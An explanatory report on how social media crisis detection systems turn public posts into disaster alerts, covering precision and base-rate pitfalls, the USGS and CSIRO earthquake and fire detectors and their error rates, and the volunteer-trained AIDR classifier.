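# Failures of Social Media Crisis Detection Systems in Real Disasters

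## How software turns social media posts into disaster alerts

Social media crisis detection systems collect public posts, pick out those that seem to concern a disaster, and show the result to emergency staff as a message, list or map. An alert is a message that a disaster or a need for help may exist at a particular place. Some systems try to detect an event, such as an earthquake or flood, before official reports arrive. Others sort posts once a disaster is under way, and a few try to find individual households that need rescue, for example by boat.

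The practice is roughly twenty years old. *Crisis Informatics*, by Reuter and Kaufhold, traces it to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which citizens built wikis (websites anyone can edit) to gather information about missing people. Christine Hagar coined the term "crisis informatics" in 2007 for the study of how people and agencies use information technology in emergencies. One of the earliest known uses of Twitter in a disaster was during wildfires near San Diego that same year, according to *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014). After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak. Over 80% were in Haitian Kreyòl, which most aid workers did not speak, according to *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers and early language software translated,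 sorted and mapped the messages.

Science agencies, emergency operations centres (the rooms from which a county or state coordinates its response), humanitarian bodies and companies all run such tools today. Government scientists in the United States and Australia have used them to detect earthquakes and fires. The American Red Cross opened a centre for monitoring social media, and the company Dataminr sells alerts. In *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 emergency managers in the United States and Europe, and Dataminr was among the tools they named. More than three quarters said that their agency used social media daily or weekly. The most common purpose was communicating with the public, at a third of the answers; monitoring during a particular incident made up 24%, and continuous monitoring made up less than 20%. Only 26 of the 355 research papers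 that Lewis and colleagues reviewed described an application to a real situation, and it was unclear how many of those the crisis community had adopted.

Agencies want these tools because posts arrive within seconds and come from places without instruments. Imran and colleagues cite a comparison with seismographs in which Twitter-based detection missed many earthquakes but was faster in poorly instrumented regions. Posts also keep coming when the telephone system fails. Yang, Wu and colleagues note in *How to Save Lives with Microblogs?* (2022) that during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, emergency operators in the Houston area handled more than 56,000 calls in 15 hours but could not answer many others.

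### The path of a single post

Suppose a river floods a town at night and someone posts "water up to the windows, Mill Street, two kids here". Most systems would process this post in the same steps.

The software first collects posts by requesting them from a platform through an application programming interface (API), a channel that the platform provides for other programs. It receives the Mill Street post only if the author has a working connection and writes in public on a platform that the agency can query. For years that platform was usually Twitter, which gave outsiders far more access than its rivals did. Since it was renamed X, it has restricted free access, and emergency managers told Purohit and colleagues that posts on WhatsApp, WeChat and Nextdoor are hard to collect. The data therefore leaves out a family that asks for help in a private neighbourhood group and a street of elderly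 residents without accounts. An affected group or place that posts little or nothing that the software can collect is a coverage gap, which no later step can repair.

The simplest filter reduces the number of posts by keeping only those that contain chosen words. A filter that looks for "flood", "help", "rescue" or a hashtag would miss the Mill Street post, which contains none of them. Most posts that asked for rescue during Harvey had no hashtag either, according to *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021). Adding "water" to the list would keep the Mill Street post, but also many irrelevant posts, such as those about swimming pools or unpaid water bills.

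Another kind of filter, burst detection, raises an alert when a word appears far more often than usual. The software counts the word in a fixed window of time and compares the count with earlier windows. If "flood" normally appears four times an hour in posts from a county and now appears ninety times, something has probably happened, though not necessarily a disaster. Imran and colleagues give the example of #musicmonday, a hashtag for recommending songs, which would produce a large false event every Monday. The filter can also miss a real disaster, because one post from Mill Street cannot make a burst, and in a small village even posts from everyone awake may not be enough. *Social Sensing of Floods in the UK* (2017) reports that lowering the alert threshold finds more floods but also gives more false alarms, many of them from posts about past floods.

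A program called a classifier then assigns each remaining post to a category, such as "rescue request" (a post asking for someone to be saved from immediate danger) or "not relevant". Usually, people label hundreds or thousands of posts by hand, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier to match their labels as closely as possible. In AIDR, a system from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, volunteers do the labelling. Some newer systems skip this stage and give a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a written description of the categories. The Mill Street post is hard for either method because its author never asks for anything, and a human reader infers the request from the windows and the children. Classification is also harder in event transfer, when a classifier is used on a disaster it wasn't trained on, because place names, hashtags and habits of reporting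 change. Zhou and Zhan (2026) warn in *CrisisFake* that a test can hide this weakness if posts from the same disaster appear in both the training and the test data, because the classifier can then score well by memorising the event.

Next the software needs a location. In a 2012 count cited by Imran and colleagues, only 2% of crisis-related messages carried machine-readable coordinates, so most systems rely on geocoding, which turns a place named in a post into a point on a map. The software must recognise that "Mill Street" is a place and then look it up in a database of place names. It may mistake the "Texas" in "Texas Hold 'em" for a location, or fail to work out which of more than a dozen places called Paris a post refers to. To choose between candidates, programs use clues such as the known disaster area and the location in the author's profile. If two flooded towns in the same valley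 each have a Mill Street, these clues may not be enough, and the software may mark an exact point in the wrong town. Even when it finds the right street, a crew still lacks a house number. One emergency manager told Purohit and colleagues, "Geolocation is one of the most difficult things to do through social media". Another had written back to people to ask where they were, and said many did not want to tell the government.

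By now two hundred people may have reposted the message. Software for removing duplicates groups near-identical texts and keeps one, ideally with a count of the copies, since a high count can mark an important post. But all two hundred copies come from one author, so the count is not corroboration, which requires a source independent of the original post. The software can also wrongly merge posts from two families at opposite ends of Mill Street who happened to use similar words. And people go on sharing a plea after a boat has come. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* proposes that rescuers post updates as replies to the original request, so that later copies do not enter the list as new cases.

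The result appears on a dashboard, typically with a list of messages, graphs of volume over time and a map. The Mill Street post is now a pin on that map, usually without the doubts from the earlier steps. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) criticise recent systems for treating all claims as equally plausible once the posts have been categorised. Their method gives a language model the post and an independent estimate of the earthquake's impact, and asks for a plausibility score from 1 to 5 and a confidence score from 0 to 100. They applied it to more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes. This comparison can expose a report of collapsed towers where the ground barely shook, but it cannot establish whether there are two children on Mill Street. The style of a post does not settle whether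 it is genuine either. Zhou and Zhan describe how an AI-written plea with a plausible address could pass through a whole system and send a rescue boat to that address, and the ready-made AI-text detectors they tried on short disaster posts performed near chance.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to phone, ask a patrol to look, send a boat, wait for a second report or do nothing. During the first Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan, about 1,000 volunteers collected pleas for medical help from the Chinese platform Weibo, rang the numbers in the posts, checked each situation and referred cases to the authorities and local organisations, as Yang and colleagues describe. Weibo's form required a telephone number and an address, but the Mill Street post has no number. Staff may accept its pin without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, or they may have seen so many false pins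 that night that they ignore a true one. Checking also takes people, and in the survey by Purohit and colleagues, 36% of responses gave a lack of staff or management support as the most critical barrier to using social media in operations centres, ahead of unverified information at 29%.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

To measure a classifier, testers compare its output with the judgement of people who have read the same posts. A true positive (TP) is a real rescue request that the software selects, and a false positive (FP) is a selected post that is not a request. A false negative (FN) is a real request that the software misses; a true negative (TN) is an irrelevant post that it correctly leaves out. From these four counts come the following measures:

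- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of selected posts that are correct.
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real requests that the software finds.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) ÷ all posts, the share of incoming posts that are really of the kind sought.
- False-positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of irrelevant posts that the software wrongly selects.

A false alarm is an alert with no matching real event or need. If every selected post becomes an alert, the share of alerts that are false equals 1 minus precision. This share can differ greatly from the false-positive rate.

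If 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts are rescue requests, the base rate is 0.1%. A classifier with 90% recall finds 900 of the requests and misses 100. Suppose it also wrongly selects 1% of the other 999,000 posts, or 9,990. Staff then receive 10,890 posts, of which 900 are real requests, so precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%. At thirty seconds a post, one person would need around 91 hours to read them all. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is a nearly useless measure here because this classifier scores 99%, while a program that selected nothing would score 99.9%.

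The same calculation works for any base rate:

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Real base rates vary widely. *Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises* (2014) trained its classifier on an even split of posts from inside and outside the affected region, while in the actual data only 2.1% of posts about the Boston Marathon bombing and 2.5% of those about Hurricane Sandy came from inside. Yang and colleagues identified some 8,000 requests for Covid-19 patients among more than 100 million epidemic-related posts, or about 0.008%, though their classifier will have missed some. Here is the classifier from the example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, at four base rates:

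| Base rate | Where it occurs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | An evenly split test set | 98.9% |
| 2.5% | Posts from inside the region, Hurricane Sandy | 69.8% |
| 0.1% | The worked example | 8.3% |
| 0.008% | Requests for patients on Weibo | 0.7% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a published score means little without the make-up of the test set. In *VictimFinder*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2022) report an F1 score of 0.919 for finding rescue requests. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) They trained and tested on 3,191 hand-labelled posts from Hurricane Harvey, all of them already related to the disaster. An agency that ran the same model on an unfiltered stream should expect much lower precision. The same applies to images. *Train and Deploy an Image Classifier for Disaster Response* (2020) reports 79.5% precision and 79.9% recall for a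 program that recognises flooding, but precision would fall if floods were rarer among the incoming images.

Filtering posts before classification raises the base rate but loses some real requests. Suppose a keyword filter cuts the million posts to 50,000 and keeps 800 of the 1,000 requests. The classifier then finds 720 real requests and wrongly selects 492 other posts, so precision rises to 59%. Overall recall drops from 90% to 72%, and the lost requests are disproportionately those worded like the one from Mill Street. The 59% figure is optimistic, because the irrelevant posts that pass a filter look more like requests and the classifier will probably get more than 1% of them wrong.

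Both measures also depend on knowing which events really happened. *Social Sensing of Floods in the UK* compared its detections with official flood records. Reading the posts showed that many apparent false alarms were real floods missing from those records, so the measured precision was probably lower than the true precision.

### Three uses and the cost of an error

Agencies use these tools to detect an event, assess damage, or find people who need rescue. An error rate that is harmless for one of these purposes can be disastrous for another.

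Detecting an event is the task least affected by errors. The alert is based on many posts, so a few jokes or misread words have little effect, and a location accurate to the nearest town is often enough. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a duty officer's time if the officer can check a seismograph or river gauge, but it does much more harm if the alert goes straight to the public. A missed event reduces lead time, or may mean no warning at all if no instrument covers the area.

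A damage map also draws on many posts, so scattered errors partly cancel out, but errors that lean in one direction remain. If one district posts heavily and its neighbour has lost power, the map shows damage in the first and none in the second, and supplies may go to the wrong place. Adding more posts with the same bias only makes the map look more certain. The right settings depend on the purpose. The British flood system has a setting that gives more weight to rural floods relative to cities, whereas an agency planning an emergency response may care most about populous areas.

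When software searches for individuals who need rescue, errors on separate posts don't cancel out, because one post may be the only evidence that a household needs help. Lewis and colleagues point out that rescue work requires coordinates or a street address, while a city or even a country can be enough for a study of public opinion. A false negative may result in a death, and a false positive may send a crew to a house that isn't flooded.

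Even at 8% precision, sending a crew to every pin is worthwhile if a missed rescue is more than about eleven times as bad as a wasted trip, and almost anyone would put the ratio far higher. The problem is that there are too few crews. With 10,890 pins, fifty boats and no way to rank the pins, about four of the first fifty trips would reach someone in need. Telephoning before each trip would improve the odds with little effort, but only for posts that include a number.

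## Earthquake and fire alerts in the United States and Australia

Earthquakes suit social media detection well because thousands of people may feel the same shaking at once, some of them post about it within seconds, and researchers can later check those posts against seismograph records. Around 2010, two government science agencies built detectors that searched Twitter for such posts. One was the US Geological Survey (USGS), whose National Earthquake Information Center monitors earthquakes worldwide. The other was CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which later used the same method to look for fires. Both agencies published counts of their detectors' errors.

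### The USGS detector

The USGS team borrowed its form of burst detection from seismology. To pick out a seismic wave from background vibration, seismologists compare the average signal over a short recent window with the average over a much longer one. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, made the same comparison with posts that contained "earthquake" or one of four equivalents in other languages, such as the Indonesian "gempa". The software counted these posts in five-second steps, converted the counts to posts per minute and calculated

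C(t) = STA ÷ (m × LTA + b)

STA, the short-term average, is the rate of posts over the minute before time t. LTA, the long-term average, is the rate over the 60 minutes before that. The constants m and b set the sensitivity. The software raised an alert when C(t) rose above 1, which happens when STA exceeds m × LTA + b. It could not raise another until C(t) fell to 0.25. This rule kept one earthquake from producing a string of alerts, but it could also hide a second earthquake soon after the first.

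The team's "moderate" setting was m = 4 and b = 10. If nobody has mentioned earthquakes for an hour, LTA is zero and the software issues an alert only above 10 posts a minute. That threshold rises to 30 if people have been posting about earthquakes at a steady 5 a minute, and to 210 at 50 a minute. The constant b prevents two or three stray posts from causing an alert in a quiet hour, when even a small increase is large as a ratio. The constant m reduces false alerts when people are already using the word for other reasons. Earle and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a two-for-one offer on the restaurant chain Dairy Queen's "Oreo earthquake brownie" sundae. But m also makes the detector less sensitive in the hours after a major earthquake, when people are still talking about it and aftershocks are likely.

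Before counting posts, the software discarded any with a web link, an "@" or "RT", which marked a repost, because people who write such posts are usually commenting on an earthquake somewhere else. News also spreads more gradually than shaking does, so a rise caused by news reports often doesn't trigger the formula.

Earle and colleagues ran the detector over stored posts from August to the end of November 2009, a four-month period that they describe as five months. They counted an alert as verified if a seismic catalogue listed an earthquake that people in the area could plausibly have felt. They called an alert "possible" if its posts read like real reports and came from one area but matched no catalogued earthquake. Some of these alerts may have been for real earthquakes, since small ones go unrecorded where there are few instruments.

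| Setting | m | b | Verified earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 5 | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate | 4 | 10 | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative | 19 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The moderate setting produced 73 fewer false alarms than the sensitive setting but missed 13 more verified earthquakes, which is a good trade-off for almost any user. The conservative setting eliminated the last two false alarms but missed another 30 earthquakes.

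Both of those false alarms came from California. On 15 October 2009 people were posting about the Great California ShakeOut, a public earthquake drill. On 12 September the space shuttle had come in to land with a sonic boom, and many people wrote that the noise was not an earthquake. One person had posted beforehand that the coming bang would be a sonic boom. The software only counted uses of a word, so it could not recognise, as a human reader would, that these posts were not reporting an earthquake.

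The figure of two false alarms in about 50 alerts is optimistic, because the team chose the system's settings using the same posts it tested them on. Earle and colleagues acknowledge this and left a separate test for later. After more than two years of live running, *Feasibility of Twitter Based Earthquake Characterization From Analysis of 32 Million Tweets* (Earle, Guy and colleagues, 2014) reported a false detection rate of 9%. The system was finding two or three felt earthquakes a day, so that is about one false alarm every four days. Later rates were similar, at 9.5% in Guy and Earle's *Tectonic Shifts, Tweets, & Tactical Data Analysis* (2015) and 10% in the USGS's *Crowd-Sourced Earthquake Detections Integrated into Seismic Processing* (2016). Performance may have worsened less than these numbers suggest, depending on how the team later classified "possible" earthquakes. If the three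 in the 2009 data were false alarms, the rate there was already 9%.

By 2015 the filter also removed posts with numbers in them, posts of more than seven words, and posts containing "predict", "drill" or "song". Excluding "drill" would have removed many of the ShakeOut posts. The seven-word limit works because people who have just felt an earthquake tend to write "EARTHQUAKE!" and little else. But posts that describe cracked walls and blocked streets are usually longer, so the limit also removes much of the information needed to assess damage.

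### Why 48 out of 5,175 is not the recall

During the test period, the detector's moderate setting found 48 of the 5,175 earthquakes in the USGS global catalogue, a recall of 0.9%. That recall is a misleading measure of the detector's usefulness because most of the 5,175 were too small to feel or happened far from where people live. Nobody could have posted about those earthquakes, and few of them mattered to emergency agencies. The 48 detected earthquakes ranged from magnitude 2.0 to 7.5 and occurred near urban areas.

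A fair measure of recall would divide the number of detections by the number of earthquakes that people felt, but no complete list of those exists. The closest substitute is the USGS website "Did You Feel It?", where people report shaking. It had responses for more than 48 earthquakes in the period, so the Twitter detector missed some that people felt. The website's record is also incomplete, because 11 of the 48 Twitter detections had no responses there. The true recall is well above 0.9%, but the published data are not sufficient for a better estimate.

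Most detections came from California, Japan and Indonesia, which have frequent earthquakes and many Twitter users. When an earthquake struck near Samoa in the autumn of 2009, the researchers collected no immediate posts from Samoan communities. Posts about it increased slowly as the news spread, and the detector did not trigger. Earle and colleagues considered this correct behaviour because they did not want alerts about events that the media had already announced. But an agency that relied on posts alone would have missed the earthquake, in the kind of remote place where a detector that needs no instruments should be most useful.

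### What the speed was worth

The detector's main advantage was speed. In the 2009 data about three quarters of the alerts came within two minutes of the earthquake, and in live operation most came between 20 and 120 seconds after it. USGS needed between two minutes, in regions with many seismographs, and 20 minutes, in regions with few, to publish a location and magnitude. Even for the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in March 2011, the centre's first seismic detection came after 3.8 minutes and gave a location but no magnitude. By then people along the whole length of Honshu, Japan's main island, were posting about shaking, a sign that the earthquake was very large.

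The alert for the earthquake near Napa, California, on 24 August 2014 shows what these messages contained. The shaking began at 10:20:44 Universal Time, and the detector reacted 29 seconds later, at 10:21:13. The message to staff listed posts such as "EARTHQUAKE!" with their times. It named Alameda County as the place where people had possibly felt the earthquake, based on 3 of 13 posts. Its coordinates were about 70 kilometres from the epicentre. Such errors are typical of the method because the software locates the people who post, and more of them live around Oakland than in the hills near Napa. Guy and Earle report that 90% of detections were within 200 kilometres of the earthquake. A seismologist who wants to know which instruments to look at can tolerate an error of that size.

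The team also hoped to estimate an earthquake's severity from the words people used. Spanish speakers in Chile used "terremoto" for the magnitude 8.2 earthquake of 1 April 2014, but three days later they almost exclusively used "temblor", a milder word, for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake. The difference is plausible and might be useful, but two earthquakes in one country are too few to establish a rule.

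### CSIRO's earthquake emails

CSIRO's Emergency Situation Awareness platform (ESA) had a broader purpose. It collected posts from Australia and New Zealand, about 1,500 a minute in 2013, and looked for unusual bursts of any word. The earthquake detector ran on ESA from December 2012 and emailed the Joint Australian Tsunami Warning Centre, which watches for undersea earthquakes that could send a tsunami towards Australia.

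The two agencies defined "unusual" differently. USGS compared the last minute with the last hour, while CSIRO compared the last five minutes with a model of how often each word had appeared in the past. Robinson, Power and Cameron (2013), in *A Sensitive Twitter Earthquake Detector*, describe the test. The software first reduces each word to its stem, so that "earthquake" and "earthquakes" both become "earthquak". From historical posts it has the probability p that a post contains the stem. If the current window holds N posts, and n of them contain the stem, the software calculates

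P = Prob(X ≥ n), where X follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability p.

The software calculates the probability of seeing the word at least n times if people were posting as usual. A smaller probability means the burst is less likely to be chance, and it produces a higher alert on a colour scale from green to red. The window moves forward one minute at a time, and the software repeats the calculation for each new window.

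Suppose that one post in 10,000 normally mentions an earthquake and that 7,500 posts arrive in five minutes. The expected number of mentions is 0.75. The probability of three or more is about 4%, which is enough for the lowest alert, because CSIRO set the basic cut-off for "earthquak" and for "#eqnz", the hashtag that New Zealanders use for earthquakes, at 5%. For every other word the cut-off was 0.01%, and at that level it would take seven mentions. The detector could therefore react to a handful of posts from a thinly populated area, where the USGS formula might never reach its 10 posts a minute. But with a cut-off of 5% and a new window every minute, chance alone will produce bursts, and so will any conversation about earthquakes. Robinson and colleagues added rules to separate the real ones, which they chose after studying a year of past alerts:

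- The detector considered only the first alert of an event, and treated an event as over after 30 minutes without another alert.
- Reposts had to make up less than 18% of the posts, since somebody who reposts a message is not reporting what they felt.
- The posts had to come from the same region, with a "GeoSpread" below 4.

GeoSpread is the average of two standard deviations, one for the posts' latitudes and one for their longitudes, so it is low when the posts come from places near each other. Only around 1% of posts carried coordinates, and for the rest the software used the location in the author's profile. It gave more weight to precise locations: 13 for a suburb such as Sumner, 8 for the city of Christchurch, 4 for "New Zealand" and 1 for "Australia". GeoSpread can separate a local earthquake from a national conversation, but it cannot locate the earthquake precisely, because a value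 just under 4 degrees still allows posts several hundred kilometres apart.

In roughly its first two months, the detector sent 31 emails, of which 17 matched real earthquakes. The other 14 were false alarms, all based on very few posts. When the team replayed the same period and required more than three contributing posts, the detector would have sent 20 emails, 17 of them still matching real earthquakes, which raised precision from 55% to 85%.

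The detector sent 49 emails in five months. *An Evidence Based Earthquake Detector using Twitter* (Robinson, Power and Cameron, 2013) matched 29 of them to real earthquakes, a precision of 59%. People discussing earthquakes when none had just happened triggered the other 20. After the first 31 emails, 12 of the remaining 18 matched real earthquakes, or 67%. If both papers counted in the same way and the new rule was running by then, the rule improved precision, but by less than it had in the replay.

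In the first two months, the emails arrived on average 3 minutes and 3 seconds after the earthquake, compared with the 8 to 12 minutes a seismic centre takes to provide a location. The number of earthquakes the detector missed is less certain, because Robinson and colleagues looked for misses only among the bursts that ESA had already flagged. Their figures therefore leave out any earthquake that people felt but barely posted about. All the earthquakes in those months were minor, with magnitudes between 2.2 and 5.2, so the results do not show how the detector would have performed in a disaster.

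### Adding a classifier

The rules took account of where posts came from and how many were reposts, but ignored their content. They could not use the wording to distinguish a post about an anniversary, such as "Can't believe it's been 2 years today since Christchurch had its major earthquake", from one like "Woah! Earthquake". CSIRO therefore trained a classifier to recognise first-hand reports. It used a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary that best separates two sets of labelled examples.

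The team labelled about 2,000 posts from before mid-December 2012 to train the classifier and tested it on 1,604 later posts. Splitting by date made it less likely that posts from the same earthquake appeared in both sets. The classifier got 91% of the test posts right. It used the words in each post, the post's length, and the number of links and of other users mentioned. First-hand reports were short, rarely had a link, and contained a lot of swearing. Language software often discards very common words before classification, and CSIRO's list of words to discard included expletives. However, the classifier did slightly better when the team kept every word.

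The detector then sent an email only if the classifier judged at least half of the posts behind an alert to be first-hand reports. When Robinson and colleagues replayed the old alerts with this rule, the false alarms disappeared and the number of real earthquakes detected stayed the same. The exact gain is uncertain because the counts in their results add up to 227 alerts, but they describe reviewing 237. When the detector also examined the next alert in a sequence, it caught some earthquakes that had failed the rules at first, but with a delay of at least a minute.

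The email also began to show a plus or minus next to the text of each post, indicating how the classifier had labeled it. An officer could see in a few seconds why the software had sent the alert and disagree with it. This modest feature addresses the problem of uncertainty being lost before a result reaches the dashboard.

### Why "fire" is a harder word

In June 2013 CSIRO began using the same platform to detect fires in an area roughly the size of New South Wales. It monitored 17 words, including "bushfire", "grassfire" and "smoke". Power, Robinson and Ratcliffe (2013), in *Finding Fires with Twitter*, reviewed the first three months. The system sent 42 emails about bursts in the use of the word "fire". Twenty concerned real fires, and 12 of those contained posts that might have interested a fire agency.

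The main difficulty in detecting fires is that the word "fire" has many uses, whereas people who write "earthquake" nearly always mean an earthquake, even if it is an old or distant one. "Fire" also appears in posts about fireworks, fireplaces, wood-fired pizza, a singer who is "on fire" and the novel *Catching Fire*. Reducing words to their stems made this worse because "fired" and "firing" also became "fire", and the software falsely detected a fire on a morning when American football teams sacked seven head coaches. "Bushfire" and "grassfire" have one meaning each and caused much less trouble, but somebody who sees smoke behind the house may well write only "fire".

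Fires are also harder to detect because an earthquake reaches a whole city within seconds and thousands of people react at once, while a grass fire may have three witnesses who notice it at different times. The earthquake classifier counted only first-hand reports as correct, but the fire classifier also counted news stories and official warnings. An email about a real fire could therefore contain only what the fire service had itself announced, which may partly explain why 8 of the 20 emails about real fires were of no use.

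Power and colleagues trained a classifier on 794 posts from January and February 2013, half about real fires and half not. It classified about 85% of posts correctly in testing. They then replayed the alerts behind the 42 emails and allowed an email only if the classifier accepted a minimum share of the posts. They published precision, recall and the number of emails for each minimum, and the numbers of fires follow from those:

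| Minimum share of posts accepted | Emails sent | Real fires | False alarms | Real fires lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 42 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 48% |
| 10% | 21 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 79% |
| 20% | 16 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 76% |
| 30% | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 71% |
| 40% | 11 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 69% |
| 50% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 67% |

The 10% rule halves the number of emails and removes 17 of the 22 false alarms, raising accuracy from 48% to nearly 79%. However, recall falls from 1 to 0.8 because four real fires no longer produce an email. Stricter rules are hard to defend because moving from 10% to 20% misses three more fires to avoid two false alarms, and going beyond 30% misses still more fires without removing any more false alarms.

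Even the 10% rule is an improvement only if missing a fire is less than about four times as bad as receiving a false email, because it avoids 17 false emails but loses 4 fires. Without the classifier there were 22 false emails in three months, or fewer than two a week, and an officer who opens one and sees posts about pizza can delete it in seconds. A missed fire is plainly worse than that, unless someone has already telephoned the fire service about it. Power and colleagues called the loss of fires undesirable. The best argument for the classifier is that officers may stop opening the emails if more than half are wrong, and then miss fires anyway, but the study did not measure this risk.

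The figures look better than they are for two reasons. Recall without a classifier is 1 by definition, because the 20 fires counted are those for which the system sent an email, and any fire that caused no burst is left out. The team also compared the five cut-offs on the same 42 emails, so the best one will probably do a little worse on new emails. Adding the classifier would also have delayed some alerts, because it rejected the first alert in a sequence and accepted only a later one.

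### In the fire season the classifier hardly mattered

The 42 emails came from the southern winter, when there are few bushfires. Power and colleagues also replayed January to May 2013, which began in the very hot summer that Australians called the "Angry Summer". Without a classifier, the system would have sent 48 emails, about 38 of them on real fires. The 10% rule would have removed three of the ten false alarms but missed one real fire. In January alone, the system would have sent 22 emails without a classifier, all of them correct.

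The difference comes from the base rate of real fires. In a January with many fires, most bursts of "fire" are about real ones, so a classifier has little to remove. In July, fires are rare, but people still use the word in unrelated posts, such as those about pizza. An agency could therefore conclude that a classifier was almost unnecessary or essential, depending on whether it tested the system only in summer or only in winter. The summer result may also slightly overstate the classifier's performance, since it was trained on posts from January and February of the same year.

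### Why the false alarms did little harm

The tsunami centre could tolerate a precision of 59% because the duty officers who received the emails could check them against seismic data. For *Improving Social Media Monitoring and Analysis Tools for Emergency Management*, Mason and Power (2015) interviewed the head of the centre's earthquake section and three intelligence specialists from other Australian emergency organisations. Duty officers watched a continuous seismic feed alongside the alerts from both CSIRO and USGS. The section head said that Twitter sometimes gave them a first hint, "And then you see the seismic waves coming in." If the waves did not come, the officer knew within minutes that the email was wrong.

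The procedure also prevented an email from triggering a tsunami warning by itself. Seismologists at Geoscience Australia had to identify the earthquake, and the Bureau of Meteorology then used sea-level gauges and computer models to decide whether to warn the public. USGS had a similar safeguard. Alerts to its staff carried the words "NOT SEISMICALLY VERIFIED", and according to a US government case study, *Tweet Earthquake Dispatch*, the centre could not issue public alerts or trigger a response without verified measurements. The agency's public Twitter account announced an earthquake only after instruments had confirmed it. Guy and Earle noted the consequence on a 2015 slide: "Currently, low cost for false detections".

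From 2016, USGS used bursts of posts to choose which region its seismic software examined first, so that the software could confirm an earthquake with fewer measurements. A false burst wastes some computing time. USGS reported that in 95% of cases, Twitter and a European system based on web traffic had detected felt earthquakes before enough seismic data were available. The project had not yet recorded enough earthquakes to show how much sooner they were confirmed.

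Fire agencies cannot check a post as quickly and independently as seismologists can. Somebody usually has to compare the post with emergency calls, look at a camera or send a crew. Ruling out a false fire email therefore takes more work than ruling out a false earthquake alert, and the person reading fire emails is more likely to act on a false one or ignore a true one.

An unconfirmed alert can still be useful if the first response to it takes little effort and can be reversed. CSIRO describes a grass fire that threatened a hospital in Cloncurry, in outback Queensland. ESA gave the state's Department of Community Safety early notice, and coordinators planned an evacuation while they waited for confirmation from official channels. The evacuation took place before the fire got out of control. If the alert had been false, they would have lost only the time spent planning. CSIRO built the software,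 and its account gives no times, so it is impossible to tell how much earlier the warning came than a telephone call would have. A state police specialist whom Mason and Power interviewed recalled that ESA had also picked up an incident with a gunman before anyone reported it to the police. Both cases are encouraging, but they are successes that users or developers chose to mention, and nobody has published a count of how often an alert from either system changed what responders did.

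### Whether the systems still run

These error rates all come from software of the early and mid-2010s, and neither system can have continued unchanged. Both depended on a supply of posts that the agencies did not control. In April 2013, a fault at Twitter gave Australian posts the wrong locations for about two weeks, which left a gap in CSIRO's data. The USGS software could recover missing posts after an interruption (USGS, 2011), which helped the scientists' archive but came too late for an alert. In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access for outside programs (Mendoza, 2023, *RIP Twitter bots*).

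The last dated sign that the USGS detector was working is from May 2022, when *Citizen Seismology and its Contribution to Seismic Risk Reduction* (Bossu, 2022) listed it among the sources that the European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) had used since 2014. *Tweet Earthquake Dispatch*, the project's undated entry in a US government catalogue, still has the status "Active". CSIRO describes ESA in the present tense, but the newest item on its page is a June 2021 picture of the dashboard. Neither agency appears to have announced a closure. It is quite possible that both detectors have stopped, so other agencies should not assume that they can get alerts from either.

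The same idea is still used without a social media platform. People who feel an earthquake often look for information immediately, so EMSC watches for sudden increases in visits to its website and use of its mobile app, LastQuake. Bossu, Landès and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-time monitoring of global seismicity* that this usually reveals a felt earthquake within 10 to 90 seconds, before seismic detection. The method shares some weaknesses with social media detection, since it works only where people know the website or have the app, and it can react to events other than earthquakes. On 20 June 2024, people in Corsica, on Elba and along the Italian coast reported shaking to EMSC that was caused by a meteorite entering the atmosphere.

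## AIDR: sorting posts with volunteers and machine learning

The American and Australian detectors each watched for one kind of event, and CSIRO trained its classifiers in advance on posts about that kind of event. An aid agency can rarely prepare so well, because it does not know beforehand which country, language or needs it will face. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) built the free software AIDR for such cases. The name first stood for Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response, and later for Artificial Intelligence for Digital Response. An operator can set up a new classifier after a disaster has begun, and volunteers train it as posts come in. QCRI's main partners were the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) and the Standby Task Force, a network of trained online volunteers.

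### From keywords to categories

Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *AIDR*, describe what the operator does, and Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems*, explain what happens inside the software:

1. The operator enters keywords or a region, and AIDR collects matching posts from Twitter.
2. The operator defines categories, such as "needs" or "infrastructure damage".
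3. AIDR picks posts for people to label. It can skip near-copies and favour posts about which the current classifier has low confidence, a method called active learning.
4. Volunteers read the posts on a web page and choose a category for each. AIDR trains on 80% of these labels and keeps 20% to test the result.
5. After every 50 training labels, AIDR builds a new classifier. It uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the category, and works mainly from single words and pairs of words.
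6. The classifier gives each new post a category and a confidence score. The operator can download the sorted posts or put them on a map.

In step 3, AIDR sends uncertain posts to volunteers, but only to train the classifier. It doesn't hold these posts for review, so they can reach the map with the classifier's guess even if nobody is online. The same 2013 paper describes a slower design for cases that need a guaranteed level of quality, in which a person must approve every item. An agency that wants this approval step has to add it to AIDR. Operators should also treat the test score with caution, because if AIDR favours difficult posts for labelling, the 20% kept for testing are difficult too, and their mix of categories differs from that of the full stream.

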